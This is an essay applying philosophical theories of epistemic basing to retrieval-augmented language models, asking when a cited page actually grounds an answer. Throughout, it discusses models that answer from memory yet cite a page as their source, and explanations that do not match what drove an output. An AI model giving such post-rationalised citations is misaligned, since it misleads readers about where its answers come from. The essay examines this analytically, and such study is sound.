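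Turri suggests that his account extends to machines. If it does, it doesn't require beliefs, which makes it useful here. If a coffee machine catches fire and the fire happens to brew a perfect pot, the machine gets no credit. A system causes a type of result non-deviantly when it does so by manifesting the features that enable it to produce results of that type in a normal environment. An agent that reads, summarises and answers could pass this test, because its purpose is to carry facts accurately from page to summary to answer.

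### When a passage has the wrong kind of influence

Some extra condition is certainly necessary for language models. Nearly any text in the input affects the output, so if influence were enough for basing, almost every answer would be based on almost everything in the input. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, all small by current standards. The models gave a word a higher probability in their output when it appeared in the context, even if the researchers had picked it at random. These probabilities were usually tiny, but they could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. One model confidently completed "Greece is located on the continent of" when it had no context, but adding the single word "Asia" was enough to distract it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to whole sentences,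 including how a sentence in the context changes the probability of a different response.

A passage might change only the format of an answer. Suppose the system retrieves a page about another bridge, which gives its opening day as "12 May 1954". The model copies the style and answers "19 March 1932", where it would otherwise have written "1932". The page is a direct and actual cause of the exact words but not of the year. McCain's conditions and Turri's account therefore each give different results for the wording and for the claim. This case is easy to handle if the test concerns the claim rather than the exact words.

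Niu and colleagues found a less clear-cut example. A model completing "In Argentina, people speak the language of" favoured words such as "love" and "football". When the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" came first, the model favoured "Spanish". The context changed the content of the answer, but apparently only by indicating how to interpret the prompt. The fact about Argentina must have come from the model's memory.

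A passage might also prompt the model to recall something it already knows. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning switched on, it listed the kings and named the right one. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from that reasoning as context, leaving out the statement that gave the answer. The model still named the right king. When given meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

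However, text in the input can help to cause a correct answer even when it contains no information about the answer. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, the model answered 26.2% of one set of factual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

McCain's third condition deals well with prompted recall. If we removed the model's memory of the tenth king and left the list of the others, the model would have nothing to recall, so the list alone is not strong enough to produce the answer. His first condition also excludes the list if we count the recalled fact as a separate step. On Turri's account, whether the list causes the answer in a deviant way depends on how we describe the model's task. Recalling facts from hints is a stable ability, and if the task is to answer correctly, the list causes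 the answer in a normal way. The causation is deviant only if the task is to take answers from the supplied text.

The same passage can remind one model of an answer it has stored and give another model evidence for that answer. Calderon and colleagues consider the question of where Oasis played their first show. A model that hasn't stored the answer might infer it from the facts that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a club there, hosted early gigs by new bands. A model that has stored it might need only some details about Manchester to recall it. If a retrieved page supplied those facts, it would be part of the basis for the inferred answer but not for the recalled one, even though both answers would be "the Boardwalk".

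The hardest case is a passage that affects the answer only by mentioning it. Suppose a model is about equally likely to answer 1932 or 1923, and the retrieved page says that Sydney's trains got a new timetable in 1932. The mention makes "1932" more likely, and the model gives that year. The page is both a direct cause and an actual cause of the answer. If the page also mentions other years, McCain's third condition probably excludes it, because a model with no memory of the bridge would have no particular reason to pick 1932. If 1932 is the only year on the page, such a model might well pick it anyway. McCain could still say that a railway timetable doesn't support the answer.

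But suppose a sentence on the page does give the bridge's opening date, and the model repeats "1932" just because the token is there, as it would have done with the timetable, without using what the sentence says. The page supports the answer, directly and actually causes it, and would have been enough on its own. All of McCain's conditions hold, but the model still hasn't relied on the sentence in any useful sense.

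Turri's account gives the right result only if we can distinguish a habit of using what sentences say from a habit of repeating words. Both are stable dispositions, and he can't exclude the second for being a bad habit, since he counts fallacies as traits. There is some evidence that the two are partly separate inside a model. Niu and colleagues gave a Llama model the false sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and asked it for the capital of Nigeria. When they switched off 36 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, "Berlin" fell from second to 53rd place among the likeliest next words, and "Moscow" fell from fourth to 68th. The model's other abilities hardly changed. Different kinds of question involved different sets of heads, though, so no single set seems to control all repetition.

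In RAG, McCain's third condition has to remove only the model's memory of the answer, because a model with no memory at all couldn't read the passage. Even that is difficult to specify when an answer combines a retrieved fact with a remembered one.

### A page the model has read before

Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia and can't remember how they learned it, but they still seem justified. This suggests that a belief can still be based on the reason that first caused it, even if the person no longer has that reason and it no longer sustains the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this argument to Alvin Goldman's work on forgotten evidence. Opponents can reply that nobody is justified in a belief for which they now have no reason. They can also reply that the person does have a reason now, because they feel sure about the tigers and such feelings have proved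 reliable in the past.

A model can be in a similar position with the page it cites. Suppose it learned from an encyclopedia page during training that the bridge opened in 1932. Years later a system retrieves the same page, and the model answers from memory and cites it. The citation names the true source if the original cause matters, but if the sustaining cause matters, the answer is based on the model's weights, and the copy in the input has no effect on it.

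The sustaining cause is the better guide for anyone relying on the system because, as with the shop's refund policy, a model that answers from memory won't change its answer when the page changes. A good record on well-known facts is a reason to trust the model's memory, so the reply about reliable feelings doesn't justify a citation, which readers take as a reason to trust the page. The page is also unlikely to be the only original cause, since a model has probably seen the opening date of a famous bridge in many documents.

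*From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, ResMem, that creates this situation on purpose. A language model reads retrieved text in advance, and a separate memory component learns to shift the model's predictions towards those it makes when given the text. The model can then use what it retrieved without retrieving it again. The designers know that retrieved text shaped these later answers, whereas with ordinary training people usually know less about what shaped an answer. But if the text were corrected, the component would not reflect the correction until someone trained it again, so an honest citation would have to name the version of the text it learned from.

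## Would the answer have changed without the evidence?

On the most basic counterfactual account, a belief is based on a reason if the person would not hold the belief without that reason. This is easy to test on a language model. We can ask when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, once with a retrieved passage in the input and once without it. If the model answers "1932" only when it has the passage, the passage changed the answer.

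If the model answers "1932" both with and without the passage, it may still have used the passage the first time and its memory the second.

### A fifth leg and a lamp on a timer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre. The corner legs could keep the table upright without the centre leg, and the centre leg could do so without them. The table therefore stays up if someone removes the centre leg, even though that leg was helping to hold it. This is called overdetermination, where two causes are present and either alone would have produced the effect. A person can likewise have two good reasons for a belief, each sufficient to cause it. According to the encyclopedia, the belief is then based on both, as long as neither causes it in a deviant way.

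In preemption, by contrast, one cause produces the effect, and a backup would have produced it if the first had failed. Korcz gives the example of a lamp on a timer. The timer switches the lamp on at 7 p.m., and someone in the room would have switched it on by hand if the timer had failed. The timer is the only cause, since nobody touched the switch, but the lamp would have come on without the timer.

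When memory and passage agree about the bridge, there are three possibilities:

- Both contributed to the answer, and either would have been enough.
- The passage produced the answer, and memory would have produced it otherwise.
- Memory produced the answer, and the passage would have produced it otherwise.

In all three cases, the model still answers "1932" after the passage is deleted. With the passage present, it relied on the passage except when memory produced the answer.

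One fix is to remove causes in groups. If we could take away both the passage and the model's memory of the date, the answer would disappear. We might count the passage as a basis for the answer if it belongs to a group whose removal makes the answer disappear, and every member of the group must be removed for that to happen. This rule excludes a passage that the model can't use, because removing the memory is then enough. But it includes a passage that was only a backup. It would also count the person who never touched the switch as part of the cause of the lamp being on.

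McCain's condition that a reason must be an actual cause handles the lamp case better. If we keep the person's hand still, as it actually was, the lamp depends on the timer. To do the same in the bridge case, we would have to remove the passage while keeping the role of the model's memory fixed. Changing the input can't do that, because the model may use its memory differently once the passage is gone.

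### So-Hyun's two reasons

The simple test can also be wrong in the opposite way. Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring* describes So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog and recalls that dogs that look like that are typically Chinese Cresteds. At the same moment, her friend Adede points at the dog and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun now has two independent reasons for the same belief. But she doesn't trust Adede about dogs, even though she has evidence that she should. Adede's remark matters only because it made So-Hyun notice the dog and jogged her memory.

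So-Hyun would not have formed the belief without the remark, so the simple test implies that the remark is her basis. Neta thinks the remark is a reason *why* she believes it, but not a reason *for which* she does. A retrieved page can have the same role if it triggers a model's recall of a date already in its memory.

Neta considers a better test, which is whether So-Hyun should become less confident if she now discovers that one of her reasons is false. She doesn't need to if she learns that Adede never said the dog was a Chinese Crested, but she does if she learns that Chinese Cresteds don't usually look like that. Her belief is therefore based on her recollection of how the breed looks.

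Neta accepts that this test gives the right result in many cases, perhaps all, but objects that it gets the explanation backwards. Losing the recollection would threaten So-Hyun's belief because the belief is based on it. This is a serious fault if the test is meant to define basing, but it matters less if the test is only meant to detect basing, since an effect can be a reliable sign of its cause.

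For a model, the equivalent would be to leave the passage in the input and add a notice that its date is a misprint. A model that took 1932 from the passage should then become less confident. A model that also remembers the date should lose only some of its confidence, so its answer might not change. The test also concerns the rational response, but a model might overlook the notice or overreact to it.

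### The lawyer who believes the cards

Overdetermination shows that a belief can be based on a reason even if the person would still hold the belief without it. In 1971 Keith Lehrer made the stronger claim that a belief can be based on a reason that has no effect on it at all.

His example concerns a lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. All the evidence indicates that the client committed seven of them, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the cards right. He understands the proof, but the crimes are so grisly that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that one man killed all eight victims. Only his faith in the cards, not the proof, is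 emotionally strong enough to overcome that wish.

Lehrer thinks the proof gives the lawyer knowledge. If so, and if knowledge requires a belief based on good reasons, the lawyer's belief must be based on the proof. Yet the lawyer would believe in his client's innocence even without the proof, because of the cards, and he would stop believing in it without the cards, even if he still had the proof.

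Alvin Goldman rejects Lehrer's verdict. When he clearly imagines the lawyer basing his belief solely on the cards, it seems wrong to him to say that the lawyer knows, or even has a justified belief. Robert Audi, whose arguments Korcz reports, gives reasons for this reaction. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have believed his client guilty. He would have believed his client innocent even if the client had been guilty, and the cards could also have led him to believe other falsehoods, such as that the client's spouse was the killer.

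Korcz replies that Audi's points depend on the cards being unreliable. If the cards are always right and the lawyer knows it, his faith in them is rational. Korcz thinks the lawyer can still base his belief on the proof, because he sincerely recognises that it supports what he believes.

Bondy and Carter offer a simpler case in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*. A lawyer works for brain scientists who have made it impossible for evidence about her client's guilt or innocence to affect her beliefs. She reasons skilfully from good evidence to the conclusion that he is innocent, and she would let the evidence affect her beliefs if she could. Bondy and Carter argue that she really does infer his innocence from the evidence, and that this is enough for her belief to be based on it. They contrast such cases with Sam, who has seen a reliable forecast giving a 95% chance of rain but doesn't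 trust forecasts. Sam believes it will rain only because she woke up feeling sure of it. The evidence has no causal effect on the belief in either case, but only the lawyer regards her evidence as a good reason for what she believes.

They stop short of saying that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, because he could easily have drawn a different card. They also leave open that people can draw inferences only if evidence normally affects their beliefs. These lawyers would then be exceptions that depend on that normal pattern.

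A model that answers from memory and then correctly explains how the cited page supports its answer is much like the lawyer, with memory in place of the cards and the page in place of the proof. If Lehrer is right, the page it cites might be a genuine basis for its answer. But Audi's considerations seem to matter more here, even if the model's memory is as reliable as Korcz's improved cards. Such a model won't change its answer when the page is corrected, just as the shop's chatbot kept quoting the old refund period.

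### Swain lets the backup count

Marshall Swain wanted to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer and still treat basing as a kind of causal connection. On his theory, a belief is based on a reason if the reason either caused the belief or was a "pseudo-overdeterminant" of it. An event *c* is a pseudo-overdeterminant of an event *e* if it meets these conditions:

1. *c* did not cause *e*.
2. Some other events did cause *e*.
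3. If none of those other events had occurred, but *c* and *e* had both occurred anyway, then *c* would have caused *e*.

Swain's third condition asks us to imagine that the cards are gone and the lawyer *still* believes in his client's innocence, even though merely taking away the cards would make him go back to believing that his client was guilty. To keep his belief without the cards, he can't have the wish to believe in a single killer, because that wish would have prevented the belief. Without the wish, nothing stops the proof from convincing him. The proof is therefore a pseudo-overdeterminant, and his belief is based on it.

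Korcz warns against confusing Swain's theory with the claim that the reason would have caused the belief if the actual cause hadn't. Without the actual cause, the person might have acted differently, stepped in front of a bus and never formed the belief. Swain's theory concerns a situation where the person still holds the belief, and which is otherwise as close as possible to the actual one, with the fewest changes to the person's other beliefs and reasons.

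Jonathan Kvanvig pointed out that a backup can have its own backup. If the lawyer had also consulted a fortune-teller, who would have convinced him if the cards had not, then without the cards his belief would have been caused by the fortune-teller rather than the proof. Swain can deal with this by removing the fortune-teller as well. Such series of backups are common in RAG because a retriever often returns several passages that give the same date.

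### Does a passage that merely agrees become a basis?

On Swain's theory, post-rationalisation looks very much like basing. Suppose a model answers "1932" from memory while a passage in its input gives the same year. Memory caused the answer, and the passage did not. But if the memory had been missing and the model had still given that answer with the passage in its input, the passage would have caused it, because the model can read. The passage is therefore a pseudo-overdeterminant, and the answer counts as based on it. The same would be true of almost any competent model and any passage in its input that states the answer.

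Swain requires the person to have the reason by the time they hold the belief, so a passage that a separate search found after the model had finished writing would not count as a basis for its answer. But this requirement only excludes systems that retrieve after writing, and a model can also post-rationalise with a passage that was in its context from the start.

A defender of Swain might say that when we remove the model's memory, we should assume that it still ignores passages. The passage then could not have caused the answer, so the answer would have to be a lucky guess. But it is hard to see why Swain should keep this habit fixed when he lets the lawyer's wish disappear.

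The habit may also depend on the remembered answer. Korcz describes a second lawyer, who finds proof that her client could not have obtained the murder weapon. She dismisses it because the cards have persuaded her that his character is the only reason he is innocent. Her belief in his innocence is clearly not based on the proof. But without the cards, she would have had no doubts about the proof and it would have convinced her, so Swain's theory implies that her belief is based on it. A model that ignores a passage because it already has an answer is in the same position, since removing the remembered answer would also remove its reason for ignoring the passage.

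Joseph Tolliver raised a different problem, about the direction of basing. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She knows that either can be calculated from the other. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But Tolliver claims that if whatever caused her belief about the length had been absent and she had still held both beliefs, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. If he is right, Swain's theory makes each belief a basis for the other. Tolliver developed his own theory partly to avoid this result.

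The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a reply. The student would have to make an inference that she never actually made to get from the period to the length. If Swain treats that inference as too large a change in her situation, the counterexample fails. His verdict on Lehrer's lawyer would stay the same, because the lawyer has already worked through the proof.

Systems that search with a draft answer raise a closely related problem. A draft containing "1932" leads to a page containing "1932", as the length led to the period. If the model never takes the date from the page, the reply to Tolliver helps, because getting the answer from the page would require an inference that the model didn't draw. But a model that cites the page has usually connected it to its answer, if only by finding the same year in both. If that match counts as drawing the inference, an agreeing passage becomes a basis for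 the answer as soon as the model cites it.

Swain's condition is useful because it identifies when the model *could* have got the answer from the passage. Korcz accepts that any reason for a belief is at least a counterfactual cause of it, but he doubts that anyone can turn this into a satisfactory definition. If a citation meant only that the model could have used the passage, readers would learn very little about how it reached the answer.

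### What happens when a reason is lost

On dispositional accounts, roughly, a belief is based on a reason if and only if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason (Bondy, 2017, *Epistemic basing relation*). This sounds like the simple test, and it faces the same difficulty with So-Hyun if we suppose that she trusts Adede after all, because she could then lose either reason and keep her belief.

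But a disposition can exist without showing itself. A fragile glass wrapped in foam doesn't break when someone drops it. A dispositionalist could say that So-Hyun's second reason works like the foam, hiding her disposition to give up the belief if she lost the first reason. We can test whether the glass is fragile by dropping one like it without the foam. Similarly, we can ask a model about facts it can't have in memory, such as the contents of a private report. That would show whether the model can follow a passage, but it may follow passages only when it has no answer in memory.

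Dispositionalists disagree about how causal their account is. *Epistemic Reasons and the Basing Relation* (2001), a dissertation, argues that one belief can depend counterfactually on another without any causal relation between them. It ends with a mixed theory in which background beliefs are related in this non-causal way, while beliefs in active thought are causally related. A model's answer on a particular occasion seems closer to active thought.

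*The Basing Relation* (2019) describes dispositionalists as making a stronger demand, that the person must *manifest* the disposition. A model that checks its memory first and turns to the passage only if memory fails has a disposition to use passages, but it doesn't manifest that disposition when asked about the bridge. This version of the account therefore gives the right result, but we can't apply it without knowing how the model reached its answer.

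Neta's other objection concerns how people lose justification. Suppose So-Hyun learns that this particular dog is very atypical of its breed. She still remembers what Chinese Cresteds usually look like, but that memory no longer justifies her belief. A dispositionalist would say this is because she now has reason to distrust her disposition to move from the memory to the belief. Neta replies that such reasons are not always enough, since people can be justifiably mistaken about which dispositions they have.

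Patrick Bondy argued in 2016 that any plausible account of basing needs counterfactual concepts, and he offered two related analyses that use them. Bondy and Carter list his paper among the causal accounts in *Well-Founded Belief*, a survey of the field. Causal and counterfactual approaches are compatible, because someone can hold that basing is a causal relation and still need counterfactuals to say which causal relation it is, as McCain does with his interventions. The simple test is flawed because it uses only one counterfactual, about what would happen if the evidence were absent, when others are available.

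### Necessity and sufficiency in a model that already knows

Removing a passage is a poor test of whether a RAG model used it when the model already knows the answer. The model can then answer from memory, so its answer changes little even if it had used the passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives an example from software documentation, in which a passage correctly states that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a library for handling data. If the model already knows this, a method that scores passages by removing them can give this one a score near zero, as if it were irrelevant.

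Researchers can measure smaller effects by looking at probabilities as well as answers. Let $q$ be the question, $P$ the set of retrieved passages, $d$ one of those passages and $y$ the answer. The necessity of $d$ is how much the log-probability of the answer falls when we remove it:

$$N(d) = \log p(y|q,P) - \log p(y|q,P \setminus d)$$

Its sufficiency compares the passage alone with the full set:

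$$S(d) = \log p(y|q,d) - \log p(y|q,P)$$

A passage is highly necessary if $N(d)$ is large, and sufficient if $S(d)$ is close to zero or positive. With natural logarithms, a difference of one unit, called a nat, means the answer is about 2.7 times as likely. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of log ratio to measure the influence of a single token in a prompt. SelfCite, a 2025 method that Abbas and colleagues discuss, defines rewards for both necessity and sufficiency.

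Trinh and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency by whether the model answers correctly. A passage is necessary if removing it leads to a wrong answer, and sufficient if a small selection containing it is enough for a right one. A passage can easily be sufficient without being necessary. If two retrieved passages both give 1932, removing one makes almost no difference, even to a model with no memory of the bridge. Removing both together reveals this overdetermination within the input, but the model's memory is harder to remove.

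Trinh and colleagues think a good method should give a passage the same importance score before and after the model learns its contents in training. This makes sense if the aim is to identify useful evidence. If the aim is to measure reliance, perhaps the score should fall, because a model that has learned a fact may stop using the passage that states it. But the score can fall even if the model still uses the passage exactly as before.

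Knowing what was in a model's training data also doesn't show whether an answer came from the retrieved evidence. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a model may still read a document it has memorised, and that a new document may prompt it to recall something similar. The paper's method can detect average differences in how a model internally processes training documents and new ones, but it can't show which source any particular answer came from.

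### Three models and one bridge

Suppose three models answer "1932" when they have the passage about the bridge. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "1932" without the passage | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "1932" with the passage | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gain from the passage, in nats | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.88 |
| Answer when the passage says 1957 | 1957 | 1932 | 1957 |

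The gain, or the necessity of the passage, is $\ln(0.97/0.80) \approx 0.19$ for A and B and $\ln(0.97/0.02) \approx 3.88$ for C. The removal test therefore separates C from the other two but can't separate A from B. C clearly needed the passage, although the gain alone doesn't show whether C took the date from it or needed it as a reminder. The test also has a ceiling, because a model that already gives "1932" a probability of 0.80 can gain at most $\ln(1/0.80) \approx 0.22$ nats, however heavily it relies on the passage. Abbas and colleagues conclude something similar about their own detector, which compares a model's probabilities with and without the passages. They say it measured what the model knew rather than what it used.

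Sufficiency has a matching weakness. Suppose the system also retrieved a passage about the railway across the bridge, which gives no date and has no effect on any of the models. With only that passage, A and B would still give "1932" a probability of 0.80. The passage's sufficiency is therefore −0.19 for A and B, close to the best possible score even though the passage is useless, and −3.88 for C.

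Changing the year in the passage to 1957 separates A from B, because A's answer follows the passage and B's doesn't. But this test can't separate A from C, because it doesn't show what either model knew beforehand. Only the two tests together distinguish all three models.

It would still be a mistake to conclude that B ignores the passage. A and B might be following these rules:

- A gives 85% of the weight to whatever year the passage states and 15% to its memory. When the passage says 1932, the probability of "1932" is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.97. When it says 1957, "1957" gets about 0.85 and "1932" gets 0.12.
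- B treats the passage as one piece of evidence, which makes the stated year eight times as likely relative to the others. When the passage says 1932, the probability of "1932" again comes to 0.97. If B's memory gives 1957 a probability of 0.01, a passage that says 1957 raises it only to about 0.07, while "1932" falls to about 0.75.

This version of B does use the passage, but its memory is too strong for one surprising page to change its answer. A careful person might do the same. The probability of "1932" after the edit is therefore more informative than the answer alone. If it drops below the 0.80 that B started with, the year in the passage had some influence. If it stays well above 0.80, the rest of the passage was probably helping B remember the date.

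A's behaviour is ambiguous too. One version of A might always take the date from the passage. Another might start with the date in its memory and switch only if the passage gives a different one. When the passage gives 1932, the first version's answer comes from the passage and the second's comes from memory. An operator might be equally happy with either, since both will follow a corrected page. But if they give the same probabilities for every possible passage, no change to the input can show which of them produced the answer.

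## Must the model treat the evidence as a reason?

Causal and counterfactual accounts concern the effect that a reason has, or would have, on a belief. On doxastic accounts, as Bondy describes them, a belief is based on a reason if the reason seems to the believer to be a good one for holding it. These accounts might help with a case that troubled the causal accounts, in which a model repeats "1932" only because the token is on the page. The model doesn't seem to treat the page as evidence of when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, or of anything else.

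### Tolliver's conditions and Leite's moles

Joseph Tolliver, who raised the pendulum problem for Swain, proposed a doxastic theory of his own in 1982. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a person bases a belief *b* on a reason *r* if and only if they meet three conditions:

1. They believe both *b* and *r*.
2. They believe that the truth of *r* is evidence for the truth of *b*.
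3. Let *h* be how likely they now think *b* is. If they were only now coming to believe *r*, they would become more confident that *b* is at least that likely.

The last condition makes basing one-way. When the physics student measures the pendulum's length, she becomes more confident about its period, but her belief about the period doesn't make her more confident about the length, because she needed the length to calculate it.

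These conditions don't require *r* to have helped produce the belief. Lehrer's lawyer meets them because he takes the proof as evidence of his client's innocence, even though only the cards convince him. If a model has beliefs at all, it would also meet them when it answers "1932" from memory and correctly judges that the page confirms that answer.

In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, Leite describes a man who says his lawn has moles because it is full of holes, hillocks and collapsed tunnels. When someone asks whether these are good reasons to think a lawn has moles, he replies that he has no idea. Leite finds it almost impossible to imagine a competent adult saying this without joking. The state of the lawn can't be the man's reason for his belief if he doesn't regard it as a reason.

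Leite also thinks that, except in irrational cases, people can make something their current reason for a belief by sincerely citing it in defence of the belief, however they first came to hold it. A student who learned the bridge's date years ago and now sincerely defends it from this term's textbook would therefore base the belief on the textbook. If this is also true of models, post-rationalisation looks much less like a fault, because citing the page could make it the basis for the answer.

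But if the student sincerely cites the textbook as the reason for the date, and the textbook turns out to have a misprint, the student has to reconsider the date or find another reason for it. Leite describes basing a belief on a reason as holding it so that its justification depends directly on how good the reason is. A model that keeps answering "1932" regardless of the date on the page doesn't hold its answer in that way. It may have a good reason in its memory, but it cites the page instead.

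### Children, Ezekiel and the pretzel bar

Young children seem to have reasons for what they believe, although they have no concept of evidence. One reply is that the direct, wordless awareness of support that Moser described would be enough. Ye adds that a thought such as "if it looks like a table, there's a table" is enough, even if the person doesn't consciously think it. Leite is more willing to accept the consequence, since he sees no reason why two-year-olds and dogs should be capable of every kind of justification that adults can have.

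Language models have almost the opposite problem. They can discuss evidence fluently, but what they write about it may have no connection to how they reach their answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Ezekiel, a cult member who believes whatever his leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. Accepting it clearly doesn't make his belief about the price of bread, for example, based on his belief in God. A doxastic theory therefore needs to restrict where the belief about the reason can come from. Developers create a slightly similar situation when they instruct a model to treat every retrieved document as reliable and to cite one for each claim. The model may then present a page as a reason because of that instruction, without assessing the page's content.

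The remaining objection is that people can have reasons they are unaware of, like the patrons who believe a bar sells pretzels because of subliminal messages. A defender of the doxastic view could reply that the messages only cause the belief and are not the patrons' reason for it. But that reply would seem to deny that people have reasons for many ordinary beliefs. For example, people can often tell that a friend is upset without knowing what in the friend's face they are responding to.

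### Korcz's either-or account

Korcz, whose survey called the causal view standard, proposed a theory in 2000 that accepts two routes to basing. Somewhat simplified, a belief is based on a reason the person has if either of these is true:

- The reason causes or sustains the belief through a chain made up only of beliefs, reasons and inferences, and the person has not rejected the reason.
- The person regards the reason as a good one for the belief, they do so because of both the reason and the belief, and they hold no contrary view of it.

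The pretzel messages qualify by the causal route and the lawyer's proof by the reflective route. Ezekiel's belief in God doesn't qualify, because he got his view of it as a reason from Exidor.

Someone rejects a reason when they believe it is no longer a good one and hold no belief that contradicts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes Pablo Neruda is a great poet because Neruda was a revolutionary and all great poets are revolutionaries. He later sees that this argument is invalid, but by then he also believes that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that everyone who wins it is a great poet. He still believes that Neruda is a great poet and that Neruda was a revolutionary, but the second belief is no longer his reason for the first.

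Critics complain that Korcz has merely joined two theories to escape counterexamples. The reply is that people take account of evidence in two ways, by forming beliefs because of it and by reflecting on it. That seems true of people, but for RAG the reflective route is too permissive. Suppose a model answers from memory, then reads the page, recognises that it gives the opening date and cites it. The model would count as basing its answer on the page. (A model that merely matched the digits would not.) The reader would still have no assurance that the answer would change if the page did.

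### Ye's condition on the causing

Ye holds that a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it.

Ye explains this with the example of a computer mouse. Pressing the button triggers a movement on the screen, but it has this effect because engineers built the computer that way. Similarly, the evidence triggers a belief, and it can do so because the person considers it good evidence.

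Evidence and the view that it supports a belief can both help cause that belief without the belief being based on the evidence. Suppose I think that the room is hot and that this is a sign I am sweating. These thoughts excite me, the excitement makes me sweat, and I then notice that I am sweating. Both thoughts helped cause my belief that I am sweating, but the heat of the room is not my reason for holding it.

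Ye's condition also excludes the regular but irrelevant habits that are a problem for Turri's account. For example, Joe always runs when he thinks he is late for class, and he always notices when he is running, but his lateness isn't his reason for thinking that he is running.

Of the theories with a doxastic element, this one fits RAG best. It excludes post-rationalisation because it requires the page to cause the answer. It also excludes a model that repeats "1932" only because the token appears on the page, since that model would give the same answer whether or not it took the page to support that date.

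Ye distinguishes basing from *proper* basing, which requires that the belief that the evidence supports the conclusion is itself justified. Suppose a detective is convinced by strong evidence that John is the murderer, but thinks the evidence points to John only because of a tea-leaf reading. His belief is based on the evidence, but not properly. A model that follows retrieved pages only because the prompt labels them reliable is more like this detective than like Ezekiel, since the pages do change its answers.

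### What would count as taking a page as a reason?

The most obvious candidate is a stated reason, such as "The page gives the opening year as 1932". Bondy also lists a kind of account that appeals to what people would say in defence of their beliefs. But a model can state such a reason whether or not the page affected its answer, so stated reasons are useful only if they turn out to be accurate about what affected the answer.

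An internal representation of relevance would be closer to what Ye has in mind. For example, the model might represent a sentence as being about the bridge's opening and not about a railway timetable. Finding such a representation wouldn't be enough, because the model might not use it. Researchers would need to alter the representation without changing the page. If the page then no longer influenced the answer, the representation would have a role like that of the belief about support that Ye describes.

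It is easier to observe whether a model tends to discount bad sources. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, since replaced by newer models, on questions with evidence of varying quality. Both models stated more confidence when the evidence came from an authoritative source than from an anonymous post or a private individual. They handled evidence that reached the right answer by luck, such as through a guess or a vague memory, less well. On science questions, such evidence raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 88%, while its average stated confidence fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.2%. The model apparently took answers from this evidence without reporting more confidence in them. Some of the guesses may also have cued answers it had already stored.

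Ye argues that a disposition can't replace a belief about what the evidence supports. Suppose a detective learns that someone drugged his coffee and that the drug impairs reasoning without the victim noticing. The fingerprints still point to the same suspect, so a habit of believing what fingerprints indicate is as reliable as before. But the detective has lost his justification for thinking that he has read the evidence correctly.

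A developer could test for something similar by telling a model that it often confuses construction start dates with opening dates. The page about the bridge would support 1932 just as strongly, but a model that judges what its evidence supports should now check its reading of the page. But Ye's argument is about when beliefs are justified. For an operator who only wants to know whether answers come from the pages, a disposition is probably enough, provided it controls how much influence each page has.

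### Do models have beliefs?

Doxastic theories may not apply to language models if models have no beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that a dictionary carries information without knowing anything. They assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. A belief is correct only if it is true, so someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, while someone who merely imagines it is not.

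Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, sets a different standard for the model's internal states. A state meets this standard if it improves the predictions, even if what it represents is false. Hofweber and colleagues therefore think that a model with only this training may have no beliefs. Developers usually train models further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. If the raters prefer truthful answers, truth can become part of the standard, and the model's internal states can then be beliefs.

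Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to infer how strongly a model believes something from its next-token probabilities. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* is more sceptical about such measurements. Those probabilities apply to tokens, and it is unclear how to derive confidence in a proposition from them. If a model is asked how confident it is, its reply depends partly on chance. Asking many times helps, but the spread of replies depends on sampling settings the user chooses. Models might have degrees of confidence that none of these methods measures correctly.

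Tolliver and Ye need both a belief that the bridge opened in 1932 and a belief that the page supports that date. By Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning, rewarding true answers might produce beliefs about bridges but none about pages, since a model can earn the reward by answering from memory. Rewarding citations that support their claims would be more likely to produce beliefs about pages.

For RAG, it seems sensible to keep the structure of Ye's theory but drop its belief requirement. A page would then be the basis of an answer if it affected the answer *because* the model had registered the page's content and its relevance to the question. This leaves open whether registering these things counts as belief.

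### Chacón Sartori's argument that models lack basing

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. His evidence comes from two tasks in which a model repeatedly proposed a change, explained why it should work and received the result. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check.

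| Task | Changes that helped | Explanations that matched the measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making compiled programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
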